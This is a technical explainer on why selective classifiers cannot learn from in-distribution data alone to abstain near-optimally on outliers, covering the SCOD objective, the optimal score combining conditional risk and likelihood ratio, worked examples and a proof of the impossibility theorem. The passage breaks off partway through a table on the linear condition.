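# Why a classifier cannot learn when to abstain on outliers from in-distribution data alone: the PAC impossibility theorem and its assumptions

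## Background: classifiers that may abstain, and what it means to learn

A selective classifier may decline to answer. Suppose a hospital uses a program that names the disease shown in a lung scan, and its developers trained it on scans from before 2019. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) points out that such a system may miss abnormalities due to COVID-19, because its training data contained none. If COVID-19 is not among the diseases the program can name, any answer it gives on a scan showing COVID-19 is wrong, so it should pass the scan to a radiologist. It should do the same with an ordinary scan that it would misread.

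Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, proved that no algorithm given only ordinary labelled examples can learn to abstain nearly optimally for every possible source of ordinary inputs and every possible source of foreign ones. More ordinary examples do not help, because without further assumptions they do not determine where the foreign inputs will fall.

### Ordinary inputs, outliers and the selector

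Let x stand for an input, such as a scan, and y for its label. *In-distribution* (ID) data are labelled examples (x, y) from the distribution p_I that supplies the training sample. An *outlier*, or out-of-distribution (OOD) input, comes from another distribution p_O, which contributes nothing to the training sample. Outliers are inputs of the same format: a scan that shows a new disease is still a scan. In use the classifier meets both kinds together, a situation known as *contamination*. If a fraction π of the inputs are outliers (the *outlier share*), the inputs in use follow the mixture

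p(x) = (1 − π) p_I(x) + π p_O(x).

Nothing attached to an input shows which part of the mixture it came from.

A selective classifier is a pair (h, c). The classifier h assigns each input a label, and the selector c assigns each input a probability of answering. On input x, the pair outputs h(x) with probability c(x) and otherwise abstains. A selector that always outputs 0 or 1 is good enough in most practical settings, but the general definition allows probabilities in between because the best rule sometimes has to break ties at random.

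To measure performance one also needs a loss ℓ(y, h(x)), the cost of answering h(x) when the right label is y. The simplest choice is the 0–1 loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Write E_I for an average over ID examples and E_O for an average over outliers. The ID acceptance rate, the outlier acceptance rate and the selective risk are then

tpr(c) = E_I[c(x)],

fpr(c) = E_O[c(x)],

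R_S(h, c) = E_I[ℓ(y, h(x)) c(x)] / tpr(c).

TPR and FPR are the true positive rate and false positive rate, with ID inputs as the positive class. Selective risk is the average loss on the ID inputs that the selector accepts, and it is undefined if the selector accepts none.

Take 1,000 inputs, of which 900 are ID and 100 are outliers. If h answered every input, it would mislabel 90 of the 900 ID inputs. Suppose the selector accepts 720 ID inputs, including 18 that h mislabels, and 30 outliers. Then tpr is 720/900 = 0.8, fpr is 30/100 = 0.3, and the selective risk under 0–1 loss is 18/720 = 0.025. The user receives 750 answers, of which 48 (6.4%) are bad, 30 of them on outliers. Now suppose 500 of the 1,000 inputs are outliers and the selector is the same. It accepts 400 of the 500 ID inputs, including 10 that h mislabels, and 150 of the 500 outliers. The user now receives 550 answers, of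 which 160 (29%) are bad, although tpr, fpr and selective risk are unchanged.

Whoever runs a classifier seldom knows the outlier share, and it may drift. Franc and colleagues therefore state the task in terms of quantities that do not depend on it. Their *SCOD problem* (for "selective classification in the presence of out-of-distribution data") is to choose h and c so as to

minimise (1 − α) R_S(h, c) + α fpr(c), subject to tpr(c) ≥ t.

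The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much accepting an outlier counts relative to misclassifying an accepted ID input. With α = 0.5, the selector in the example scores 0.5 × 0.025 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.1625, nearly all of it from the outliers. The number t is the minimum fraction of ID inputs that the selector must accept. Without this minimum, a selector could keep both kinds of error low by rejecting nearly everything.

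### Abstaining on errors, on outliers, or on both

Abstention on likely errors is by far the oldest of these tasks. Goldwasser and colleagues trace selective classifiers to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition, and Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes an optimum rule for rejection. In Chow's model, called the *reject option*, abstaining incurs a fixed loss k. Let r(x) be the *conditional risk*, the expected loss of h at x given that x is ID. Because the classifier can choose separately at each input whether to answer, the best policy is to pick the label with the smallest expected loss and abstain wherever r(x) is greater than k. With 0–1 loss and k = 0.2, the classifier answers when its chosen label has at least an 80% chance of being right.

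The penalty k can be hard to set, for instance when the harms from errors and refusals are measured in different units. One can instead cap the selective risk and answer as often as possible, or fix how often the classifier must answer and minimise the selective risk. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that both formulations have the same kind of solution as Chow's: the classifier with the smallest expected loss, a threshold on r(x) and, where necessary, a random choice for inputs exactly on the threshold. Minimising selective risk at a fixed rate of answering is the SCOD problem with α = 0. The only distribution this rule depends on is p_I, so a developer can use labelled ID data to estimate the probability of each label and compute r(x) from the estimates.

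Outlier detection instead aims to tell whether x came from p_I or from p_O, regardless of whether h would label x correctly. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) describes selective classification as concerned with difficult ID inputs, and outlier detection as concerned with inputs that are not ID.

In the example with 900 ID inputs and 100 outliers, a perfect outlier detector would accept all 900 ID inputs, including the 90 that h mislabels. Its fpr would be 0 and its selective risk 0.1. A perfect detector of ID errors would accept the 810 ID inputs that h labels correctly and reduce the selective risk to 0, but its task doesn't cover outliers, so it might accept all 100. An ideal selector for the joint task would accept the 810 and refuse the other 190 inputs. Confusing an outlier with an ID input that h would mislabel does no harm,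 since the selector should refuse both.

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, named the joint task and showed that a score that improves outlier detection can perform worse on it. They used an image classifier for 200 ImageNet categories, with pictures from the iNaturalist collection as outliers, and compared two scores for deciding what to accept. The baseline was the probability that the network gives its top label. The alternative, Energy, uses the network's raw outputs before they are converted into probabilities. Energy was better at separating outliers from ID images overall, but the gain came from mislabelled ID images, which it scored more like correctly labelled ones. It was no better than the baseline at separating outliers from correctly labelled images and worse at separating mislabelled images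 from correctly labelled ones, so it performed worse on the joint task.

### What it means to learn

The standard definition of learning in this field is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. It concerns a class H of rules from which the algorithm must choose. In the general version that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, set out, H is PAC learnable if

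there exist an algorithm A and a function m(ε, δ) such that, for every distribution D over labelled examples, every error ε and every failure probability δ (both between 0 and 1), when A receives at least m(ε, δ) independent examples from D, then with probability at least 1 − δ it returns a rule whose expected loss under D is within ε of the best in H.

Both tolerances are unavoidable, ε because a finite sample misses fine details of D, and δ because there is always some chance of drawing a useless sample, such as one that repeats a single point.

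The definition fixes the algorithm and the sample size before the distribution, so one algorithm and one sample size must work for every D. If each distribution could have its own algorithm, the definition would be trivial, because for any D there is an algorithm that ignores the data and returns a rule that is nearly the best for D. A weaker notion, *non-uniform* learnability, keeps one algorithm for all distributions but lets the number of examples depend on the distribution. A guarantee that holds for every distribution, with none excluded by assumption, is *distribution-free*.

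A simple case shows how such a guarantee is possible. Let H be finite, and suppose that some rule in it makes no errors (the *realizable* case). The algorithm returns any rule in H that agrees with all m training examples. Call a rule bad if its error under D is above ε. Each training example contradicts a given bad rule with probability above ε, so the rule agrees with all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that at least one of them agrees with all the examples is at most |H| e^(−εm). This bound is at most δ once m reaches ln(|H|/δ)/ε. For 1,000 rules, an error of 5% and a failure probability of 1%, 231 examples are enough for any D.

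### VC dimension, and the assumption behind it

Counting the rules in H doesn't work when H is infinite, so the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension*, or VC dimension, is used instead. Even the class of thresholds on a line is infinite, since it has a rule "answer 1 if x is less than a" for each number a. A class *shatters* a set of points if its rules can produce every labelling of those points with 0s and 1s. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Thresholds have VC dimension 1 because they shatter any single point, but no threshold can label the left of two points 0 and the right one 1. Intervals, which label points inside them 1 and points outside them 0, have VC dimension 2 because no interval can contain the outer two of three points and leave out the middle one.

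A class of VC dimension d can label m points in at most roughly m^d ways, compared with 2^m for an unrestricted class. For a large sample, the class therefore behaves much like a finite one of moderate size, and with high probability the training error of every rule in it is close to that rule's true error. An algorithm that picks the rule with the smallest training error then does nearly as well as the best rule in the class. For binary classification under 0–1 loss, a class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Sutherland (2025) shows in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch* that if the sample size is at most half the VC dimension, then for every algorithm there is a distribution on which some rule in H has zero error but the algorithm's error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. If the dimension is infinite, this happens at every sample size.

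All of this assumes that the training examples and the inputs on which errors count come from the same distribution D. In the finite case, this assumption is why a training example contradicts a bad rule with probability above ε. Contamination violates it, because the sample comes from p_I while the inputs in use come from a mixture of p_I and p_O. Two of the quantities in the SCOD problem, tpr and selective risk, are averages over p_I, so an ID sample still estimates them in the usual way. The outlier acceptance rate is an average over p_O, and the sample contains no examples from p_O. A small VC dimension does not help, because it guarantees that sample averages are close to true averages for all rules at once, and here there is no sample average.

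### Where the result comes from

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied whether outlier detection is PAC learnable, which was then an open problem. They found a necessary condition for learnability, used it to prove several impossibility theorems, and then looked for circumstances in which detection can succeed. Their classifier has one additional label, "outlier", and every wrong output incurs a loss, so the aim is to minimise a single expected loss over the mixture of in-distribution data and outliers.

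*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), the extended version, makes explicit how outlier detection differs from ordinary learning. The usual PAC theory is distribution-free, but a theory of outlier detection cannot be, because if p_I and p_O can be any distributions, no class that offers more than one way of dividing inputs into ID and outliers is learnable from ID data.

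In 2024 Franc and colleagues extended this to selective classification, where the selector must also refuse likely errors and keep tpr at or above t. This problem needed its own definition of PAC learnability, one that tolerates a tpr slightly below t and a small excess in cost. Their theorem applies to any class that contains at least two different selectors. They conclude that searching for an efficient learning algorithm that uses only ID data and assumes nothing about the distributions is futile.

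Both conditions in that conclusion can be challenged, and work on the second has continued. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) observe that existing detectors do reasonably well on many benchmarks despite the pessimistic theory. They think it plausible that real data have helpful properties that the theorems do not assume. For outlier detection alone, they show that, under suitable assumptions, several negative results become positive if the number of examples may depend on the distribution.

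## The best rule for abstaining, and the part that in-distribution data leave open

If p_I and p_O were known exactly, the best selective classifier could be calculated without any learning. Franc and colleagues derived it for the SCOD problem. The best selector compares a score with a threshold, where the score is a weighted sum of the conditional risk r(x) and the likelihood ratio g(x) = p_O(x)/p_I(x). Labelled ID data are informative about r but leave g almost entirely undetermined.

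### The problem in full

With the definitions of tpr, fpr and selective risk written out, the SCOD problem is to choose h and c so as to

minimise (1 − α) E_I[ℓ(y, h(x)) c(x)] / E_I[c(x)] + α E_O[c(x)],

subject to E_I[c(x)] ≥ t.

The second term penalizes every accepted outlier equally, whatever label h assigns to it. h can be any function from inputs to labels and c any function from inputs to probabilities, so the optimum is the best that any rule could achieve.

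The developer chooses α and t. At α = 0.5, lowering the outlier acceptance rate by 0.01 is worth as much as lowering the selective risk by 0.01.

### The best classifier and the best selector

The *Bayes classifier* h_B picks, at each x, the label with the smallest expected loss under p_I. Theorem 1 of Franc and colleagues states that if (h, c) is optimal, so is (h_B, c), which leaves only c to be chosen. This holds because h affects only the numerator of the selective risk, E_I[r(x) c(x)], and not the acceptance rates. Replacing h by h_B does not raise r(x) at any x, and c(x) is never negative, so the numerator cannot rise.

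For the selector, fix any classifier h, with conditional risk r. The argument has three steps.

First, the selector need not accept more than a fraction t of ID inputs. If tpr(c) = a·t with a > 1, we can replace c by c/a, which means refusing some accepted inputs at random. This divides both the numerator and the denominator of the selective risk by a, so the selective risk stays the same. It also divides the outlier acceptance rate by a. The new selector is therefore at least as good, and its tpr is exactly t.

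Second, with tpr fixed at t, the objective becomes linear in c. An average over outliers is the same as an average over ID inputs in which each input counts g(x) times, so E_O[c(x)] = E_I[g(x) c(x)]. (Where p_I(x) = 0, g is infinite and the selector should always refuse, since refusing there costs no ID acceptance.) The objective is then

E_I[((1 − α) r(x)/t + α g(x)) c(x)].

Multiplying by the constant t/(1 − α) does not change which selector is best, and it turns the bracket into the score

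s(x) = r(x) + [α t / (1 − α)] g(x).

The remaining problem is to minimise E_I[s(x) c(x)] subject to E_I[c(x)] = t. The constraint fixes the total ID acceptance at t, and each unit of it placed at x adds s(x) to the objective.

Third, the best plan is to buy the cheapest units first. Let c* accept where s(x) is below a threshold λ, refuse where it is above, and accept with probability τ where it equals λ, with λ and τ set so that tpr(c*) = t. For any other selector c with the same tpr, the product (s(x) − λ)(c(x) − c*(x)) is never negative: below the threshold both factors are zero or negative, and above it both are zero or positive. Averaging over p_I gives

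E_I[s(x) c(x)] − E_I[s(x) c*(x)] ≥ λ (tpr(c) − tpr(c*)) = 0,

so c costs at least as much as c*. This is Theorem 2. When α = 1 the selective risk drops out and the score is g(x) alone.

The factor t appears in the score because selective risk is an average over accepted ID inputs. When more ID inputs are accepted, each mistake raises that average less, so accepting an outlier matters more by comparison. The theorem holds for any h, so a developer with an imperfect network can apply it using that network's conditional risk. Randomising matters only when many inputs tie at the threshold score, and such ties usually have probability zero if inputs vary continuously.

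### A Neyman–Pearson argument

The third step is the reasoning behind the *Neyman–Pearson lemma*, a 1933 result about testing one hypothesis against another. As Heng and Soh (2025) state it in *Know When to Abstain*, the test that thresholds the likelihood ratio has the lowest rate of false acceptance among all tests with the same rate of false rejection. Here the hypothesis is "x is ID", so false rejection means refusing an ID input and false acceptance means answering an outlier. The lemma then gives the SCOD solution for α = 1, which is to accept where g(x) is small.

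For smaller α, the only change is that the selector must avoid accepting a combination of p_O and the part of p_I on which h errs, instead of p_O alone, and s(x) is the ratio of that combination to p_I, up to a constant factor. Similar reasoning covers other abstaining classifiers. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) studies two-class problems where both kinds of error must be limited. Its proof replaces any permitted rule with one that answers only when the likelihood ratio between the classes is high enough or low enough, without increasing either kind of error.

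Because s is a sum, the best rule abstains on an input that is far more typical of outliers even if its conditional risk is low. Under 0–1 loss, r(x) lies between 0 and 1, while g(x) has no upper limit. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* notes that abstaining can therefore be optimal even when the top label has probability close to 1, if p_O(x) is much greater than p_I(x). A rule that thresholds the classifier's confidence does not account for how p_O(x) compares with p_I(x).

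Setting a separate limit for each quantity is also suboptimal in general. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) considers classifiers with two scores, one for outliers and one for likely errors, each with its own threshold. Suppose the selector accepts an input only if r is at most 0.4 and g is at most 0.5, and the weight on g is 0.7. It accepts an input with r = 0.3 and g = 0.4, whose score s is 0.58, but rejects one with r = 0.45 and g = 0.05, whose score is 0.485. Accepting some inputs of the second kind in place of some of the first would lower the SCOD objective.

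Franc and colleagues tested the sum on an ImageNet classifier, estimating g with a model trained on real outliers, which developers seldom have. They measured the SCOD objective at α = 0.5 across all values of t and reported the area under the resulting curve in per cent, where lower is better. On a collection of images from 980 categories unknown to the classifier, the sum scored 6.1, the classifier's confidence alone 17.5 and the estimate of g alone 14.1. SIRC, Xia and Bouganis's non-linear combination of two scores, scored 13.2. The sum beat all three on each of five outlier collections. When the researchers tuned both combinations on the test data, the gap narrowed, and SIRC was slightly ahead on one collection (6.61 against 6.67). This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the true r and g rather than estimates of them.

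### One set of ID data, two best rules

Suppose the inputs fall into three regions, A, B and C, and the selector can tell only which region an input is in. With α = 0.5 and t = 0.7, the weight on g is 0.5 × 0.7/0.5 = 0.7. Consider two worlds with the same ID inputs and classifier error rates but different outliers. Most outliers resemble the rare, difficult ID inputs in C in world 1, and the more common ID inputs in B in world 2.

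| Region | Share of ID inputs | Error rate r | Share of outliers, world 1 | Share of outliers, world 2 | Score s, world 1 | Score s, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.97 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 6.00 | 1.45 |

For B in world 1, for example, g is 0.15/0.3 = 0.5 and s is 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.45.

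In both worlds, region A adds the least to the objective per ID input accepted, and it supplies 0.6 of the required 0.7. In world 1, B adds the next least. The selector needs only another 0.1 of ID inputs, a third of what B holds, so it accepts each input in B with probability 1/3 and refuses everything in C. If it had to accept or refuse each region whole, it would do best to accept all of A and B, and its objective would be 0.123, nearly double the optimum of 0.066. In world 2, C adds the next least and holds exactly the missing 0.1, so the best selector accepts A and C and refuses B.

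| Selector | Selective risk, either world | fpr, world 1 | Objective, world 1 | fpr, world 2 | Objective, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept A and a third of B | 0.031 | 0.10 | **0.066** | 0.32 | 0.174 |
| Accept A and C | 0.074 | 0.85 | 0.462 | 0.20 | **0.137** |

The best rule for world 2 accepts 85% of outliers in world 1, raising the objective there from 0.066 to 0.462. Using world 1's best rule in world 2 does less harm, raising the objective from 0.137 to 0.174. A compromise that accepts A, about 30% of B and about 9% of C leaves the objective 0.034 above the optimum in each world, and no selector with a tpr of at least 0.7 has a smaller worst-case excess.

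In world 2, r and g also rank regions B and C in opposite orders, because C has more errors while B has more outliers relative to its ID inputs. At α = 0.5, the difference in outliers outweighs the difference in errors. If α were below about 0.27, the difference in errors would outweigh the difference in outliers, and the best selector in world 2 would accept a third of B and refuse C, as in world 1.

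### What the ID data determine

Both worlds produce the same labelled ID data. With 10,000 examples, about 1,000 fall in C, which is enough to estimate the error rate there, 0.40, to within about 0.03. A million examples would make the estimate far more precise, but they would still be equally likely in world 1 and world 2.

A developer with only in-distribution (ID) data can obtain most parts of the optimal rule. As in selective classification without outliers, the developer can estimate the Bayes classifier and the conditional risk from labelled examples, with an accuracy that depends on how complicated the label probabilities are. The developer's choices determine the coefficient α t/(1 − α). Once the score is known, the developer can also set the threshold λ without outliers, because λ only has to make the selector accept a fraction t of ID inputs, and a sample of ID inputs is enough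 to check that.

The exception is g, because an ID sample helps to estimate its denominator, p_I(x), but doesn't restrict its numerator. For a given p_I, g can be any non-negative function whose average over ID inputs is at most 1. That average is the fraction of outliers that fall where ID inputs can also fall, and it equals 1 in both worlds of the example. So the ID data limit the overall size of g but don't determine where g is large. Under further conditions, a developer can estimate g by also recording unlabelled inputs in use, which are a second source of data.

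### Other ways to state the goal

At least three formulations other than SCOD need the same missing ingredient. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) compares them and finds that the best selector in each also thresholds a weighted sum of r and g. The formulations differ in how they set the weight and in whether the best rule depends on the outlier share π.

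The most direct approach assigns a fixed cost to each kind of mistake. Let refusing an ID input cost k, and let answering an outlier cost k_O more than refusing it. At a given x, answering is cheaper on average than refusing if

r(x) + k_O [π/(1 − π)] g(x) < k.

With π = 0 this is Chow's rule. Otherwise the rule depends on π, because the total harm from outliers grows with their number. In world 1 with k = 0.3 and k_O = 1, region B scores 0.16 when 10% of inputs are outliers, so the classifier should answer there. When half are outliers, the region scores 0.60, so the classifier should refuse. Fixed penalties never require randomising, because answering and refusing have the same expected penalty at the threshold. But like Chow's penalty, they require a common unit for all the harms.

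A second approach limits the total number of refusals. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) says this suits cases where people can process refused inputs only at a limited rate, such as a hospital with few radiologists, and traces both this idea and fixed costs to Chow. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* applies the limit to contaminated inputs. Its objective is a weighted sum of the probability that an ID input is accepted and mislabelled and the probability that an outlier is accepted, and the selector may refuse at most a fraction b of all inputs.

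Refused ID inputs and refused outliers now count toward the same limit, so the best rule depends on π. In world 1, with equal weights and b = 0.3, the best selector at π = 0.1 refuses all of C and 46% of B, and accepts 13% of outliers. If π rises to 0.5 while p_I and p_O stay the same, region C alone holds 45% of the inputs. The selector can then refuse only two thirds of C and nothing elsewhere, so it accepts 47% of outliers.

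The weight on g in this formulation depends on π and a multiplier that has no explicit formula. *Plugin estimators* recommends tuning the multiplier until the selector meets the budget, and notes that companies may be able to estimate π from logged data.

The remaining two formulations of Franc and colleagues minimise selective risk subject to two limits. One requires a minimum tpr and a maximum fpr, neither of which involves π. The other requires a minimum tpr and a minimum *precision*, the fraction of accepted inputs that are ID:

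precision = (1 − π) tpr / [(1 − π) tpr + π fpr].

The best SCOD selector for world 1 has a tpr of 0.7 and an fpr of 0.1. Its precision is 98% when 10% of inputs are outliers and 87.5% when half are, so a required minimum precision of 90% would rule it out only in the second case.

| Formulation | Weight on g(x), relative to r(x) | Does the best rule depend on π? |
|---|---|---|
| SCOD problem | α t/(1 − α) | No |
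| Minimum tpr, maximum fpr | Set implicitly by the limits and the distributions | No |
| Minimum tpr, minimum precision | Set implicitly by the limits, the distributions and π | Yes |
| Fixed costs | k_O π/(1 − π) | Yes |
| Budget for all refusals | Set by the cost weights, π and a tuned multiplier | Yes |

Xia and Bouganis's original performance measure also depends on π, because it averages the loss over all accepted inputs, both ID and outliers. Heng and Soh's approach depends on π too, because it applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma to right answers against wrong ones, whether the input is ID or an outlier. If every answer to an outlier is wrong, the ratio of wrong to right answers at x is (r(x) + [π/(1 − π)] g(x))/(1 − r(x)).

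The SCOD problem does not depend on the mixture proportion π, because selective risk and tpr are averages within p_I alone and fpr is an average within p_O alone.

However, leaving π out means that the same α can imply different trade-offs between accepted outliers and wrong answers. Suppose again that the selector accepts 720 of 900 ID inputs, with 100 outliers present. A change of 0.01 in fpr is one outlier, and a change of 0.01 in selective risk is 7.2 wrong answers, so α = 0.5 treats one accepted outlier as being as bad as 7.2 wrong answers. With 500 inputs of each kind and the same selector, one accepted outlier counts as only 0.8 wrong answers. The share of inputs refused also varies with π. The best SCOD selector in world 1 refuses 30% of ID inputs and 90% of outliers, which is 36% of all inputs at π = 0.1 and 60% at π = 0.5. A hospital that can review only a fixed number of scans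 may therefore prefer a budget for refusals, even though the best rule then depends on π.

The problem still depends on g after π is removed. Suppose a developer requires a tpr of at least 0.7 and an fpr of at most 0.15. In world 1, a selector that accepts A and a third of B meets both limits, with an fpr of 0.10. In world 2, the lowest possible fpr at that tpr is 0.20, so no selector can meet both. The ID data are the same in both worlds, so the developer cannot tell from them whether the requirement is achievable.

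## The impossibility theorem and its proof

In the three-region example, changing only the source of outliers turned the best selector into a poor one. An impossibility theorem also needs a set of distributions such that every algorithm fails on at least one of them, and a definition of failure that allows for sampling error.

### Definition and theorem

Fix a loss function, a cost weight α and a minimum ID acceptance rate t, with α and t strictly between 0 and 1. Write R(h, c) for the SCOD objective, and let (h*, c*) be an optimal solution of the SCOD problem. Under Definition 2 of Franc and colleagues, a class H of selective classifiers is PAC learnable if

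there exist an algorithm A and a function m(ε1, ε2, δ) such that, for every ε1, ε2 and δ between 0 and 1, every p_I, every p_O and every outlier share π, when A receives at least m(ε1, ε2, δ) independent examples from p_I, then with probability at least 1 − δ it returns a pair (h, c) in H with

R(h, c) − R(h*, c*) ≤ ε1 and tpr(c) ≥ t − ε2.

The definition includes the second tolerance, ε2, because an algorithm can only estimate tpr from its sample and so cannot be certain of reaching t exactly. The definition also lets the share π vary, but it would mean the same if π were fixed and known, because the sample comes from p_I alone and neither R nor tpr depends on π.

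The definition also differs from ordinary PAC learning in that it compares the algorithm's output with the pair (h*, c*), the best of all selective classifiers, rather than with the best rule in H.

Theorem 3 then states that if H contains two selective classifiers whose selectors differ, H is not PAC learnable in this sense. The result rests on four premises:

1. *Every outlier distribution is possible.* For any given p_I, outliers may fall anywhere, including where ID inputs are common.
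2. *The selector should reject every outlier.* An accepted outlier adds to the objective whatever label h gives it.
3. *The algorithm receives only ID examples.* It has no outliers and no inputs recorded in use.
4. *The algorithm must be nearly optimal for every pair of distributions.* One sample size has to be enough for all of them.

### A direct proof

Suppose ID inputs take k values, x_1 to x_k, each with probability 1/k, where k is at least 1/(1 − t). Each value has one correct label, and the algorithm may know all the labels in advance. Imagine k worlds that differ only in their outliers. In world i, every outlier equals x_i. For example, a clinic might see ten equally common patterns on its scans, and a new disease might always produce the same one of those ten.

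In world i, the best selector refuses x_i and accepts everything else. Its tpr is 1 − 1/k, which is at least t by the choice of k. Its fpr is 0, and a classifier can match the labels exactly, so the optimal value of R is 0.

Now take any selector c. In world i its fpr is c(x_i), the probability that it accepts the one value that outliers take. The average of its fpr over the k worlds is therefore

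[c(x_1) + … + c(x_k)]/k = tpr(c).

The two sides are equal because every ID value is the outlier value in exactly one world. If tpr(c) is at least t, then fpr(c) is at least t in some world. In that world, R is at least αt, while the optimum is 0.

An algorithm chooses its selector based on a sample, and it may also make random choices. But p_I is the same in every world, so the sample has the same distribution in every world. The algorithm therefore returns a given selector with the same probability in every world, whether or not that selector is right for that world.

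With k = 10, t = 0.9 and α = 0.5, let the tolerance ε1 be 0.05. A selector succeeds in world i only if 0.5 c(x_i) ≤ 0.05, so it must accept x_i with probability at most 0.1. Suppose first that its tpr must be at least 0.9, with no shortfall allowed. The ten acceptance probabilities then add up to at least 9, so the ten refusal probabilities add up to at most 1. Success in world i requires a refusal probability of at least 0.9 at x_i, so success in two worlds would require a total of at least 1.8, which no selector can reach.

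The algorithm's success probabilities in the ten worlds therefore add up to at most 1, so in at least one world it succeeds with probability at most 1/10 and fails with probability at least 9/10. With δ = 0.05, Definition 2 requires a success probability of at least 0.95 in every world, for a total of at least 9.5. The bound of 9/10 is the best possible for these worlds, because an algorithm that refuses one of the ten values at random fails with probability exactly 9/10 in each.

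Definition 2 uses a positive ε2, but the same bound holds for any ε2 below 0.08. The refusal probabilities can then add up to as much as 1 + 10 ε2, which is less than the 1.8 needed for success in two worlds.

For other values, let N be the number of worlds in which a given selector succeeds. It accepts the outlier value with probability at most ε1/α in those worlds and at most 1 in the others, so

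k(t − ε2) ≤ N ε1/α + (k − N).

When ε1 is less than α, this rearranges to

N/k ≤ (1 − t + ε2)/(1 − ε1/α).

In some world, the probability of failure is at least 1 minus the right-hand side. With t = 0.9, ε1/α = 0.1 and ε2 close to 0, this lower bound is about 8/9 for every k ≥ 10. For k = 10 it rises to 9/10 because N must be a whole number. As both tolerances shrink towards 0, the general bound approaches t, so the more ID inputs the selector has to accept, the more often an algorithm must fail in some world.

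Requiring k ≥ 1/(1 − t) makes the optimal fpr exactly 0, but a weaker version of the result needs only two points. Suppose t = 0.9 and there are two equally common values, a and b. If all outliers are at a, the best selector always accepts b and accepts a with probability 0.8, so its fpr is 0.8. If all outliers are at b, the best selector does the reverse. Any selector with a tpr of at least 0.9 must have acceptance probabilities at a and b that sum to at least 1.8, so they cannot both be close to 0.8. For small enough tolerances, every algorithm therefore fails with probability at least 1/2 in at least one of the two cases.

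The proof also works when inputs vary continuously. We can divide the inputs into ten regions that each contain a tenth of the ID inputs, and give the outliers in world i the same distribution as the ID inputs in region i. The fpr in world i is then the average acceptance probability in region i, and the average fpr over the ten worlds is again tpr. The rest of the argument is unchanged if the labels are known and error-free.

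All these worlds involve overlap, since every outlier falls where ID inputs also fall. Disjoint supports need a different argument.

### Accepting at random

The proof doesn't limit the number of ID examples. The bound would be the same even if the developer knew p_I exactly, knew the correct label of every ID input and had unlimited computing power, because none of this gives any information about i. Even an unlabelled mixture of ID inputs and outliers would give some. For example, if 10% of inputs in use are outliers, x_i makes up 19% of those inputs and each of the other nine values makes up 9%.

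With no such information, accepting at random, regardless of the input, is *minimax* for fpr, meaning that its worst-case fpr is as low as possible for its tpr. A selector that accepts every input with probability t has a tpr of t and, for every p_O, an fpr of t. No selector with a tpr of at least t can guarantee a lower fpr, because outliers might have the same distribution as ID inputs, in which case fpr equals tpr.

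Any selector whose acceptance probability depends on the input has a higher worst-case false positive rate. If its tpr is at least t and its acceptance probability varies across ID inputs, it must accept some of them with probability above t, and outliers may be concentrated there. In particular, if a selector's tpr is exactly t and it does better than chance against one outlier distribution, it does worse than chance against another.

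The possibility that p_O equals p_I is enough to prove the minimax result but not Theorem 3. When outliers and ID inputs have the same distribution, the best selector's fpr is also t, so an algorithm that accepts 90% of outliers may still be optimal under Definition 2. Theorem 3 needs the k worlds because each has a selector with zero risk. In those worlds, the smallest worst-case fpr, t, is also the smallest worst-case excess fpr.

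When the classifier makes errors, random acceptance does not minimize selective risk, because it accepts difficult ID inputs as often as easy ones. In the three-region example, with t = 0.7 and α = 0.5, random acceptance has a selective risk of 0.082 and a worst-case objective of 0.5 × 0.082 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.391. The best selector for ID errors alone, which accepts A and a third of B, reduces the selective risk to 0.031. But its fpr is 1 if all outliers fall in A, so its worst-case objective is 0.516. Random acceptance is minimax for the whole objective in this example when α is above about 0.31. Below that, accepting somewhat more of A and B and less of C gives a lower worst-case objective.

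### The linear condition

The published proof of Theorem 3 takes a different route, through the work of Fang and colleagues on outlier detection, where "outlier" is one more label. If R_in is a rule's average loss on ID inputs and R_out its average loss on outliers, its total loss at outlier share π is

(1 − π) R_in + π R_out.

A class H is learnable in their sense if some algorithm, given n ID examples, has an expected total loss that exceeds the best in H by at most ε(n), where ε(n) tends to 0 and is the same for every permitted combination of p_I, p_O and π. For bounded losses, this is equivalent to PAC learnability. They focus on sets of combinations in which π is free, meaning that if one value of π is permitted with a given p_I and p_O, so is every other value in [0, 1).

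When π is free, learnability requires what they call the *linear condition*. For every permitted p_I and p_O and every π,

lowest total loss at π = (1 − π) × lowest R_in + π × lowest R_out,

where each "lowest" is over the rules in H. (Strictly, these are infima, since the lowest value may only be approached.)

The reason is that ID examples carry no information about π. For a given p_I and p_O, the algorithm's expected R_in and R_out after n examples do not depend on π, so its expected total loss is a straight line as a function of π. For the algorithm to approach the lowest total loss at every π, that lowest loss must also be a straight line. In other words, for any tolerance there must be a single rule in H that is nearly the best for both ID inputs and outliers.

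Suppose ID inputs are equally likely to be *a* or *b*, their labels are known, and all outliers equal *a*. Under 0–1 loss, a rule that accepts both values has R_in = 0 and R_out = 1, so its total loss is π. A rule that accepts *b* and refuses *a* has R_in = 1/2 and R_out = 0, so its total loss is (1 − π)/2. Accepting *a* gives the lower total loss only if π is below 1/3.

| Outlier share π | Total loss if a is accepted | Total loss if a is refused | Lowest total loss | Value required by the linear condition |
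|---|---|---|---|---|
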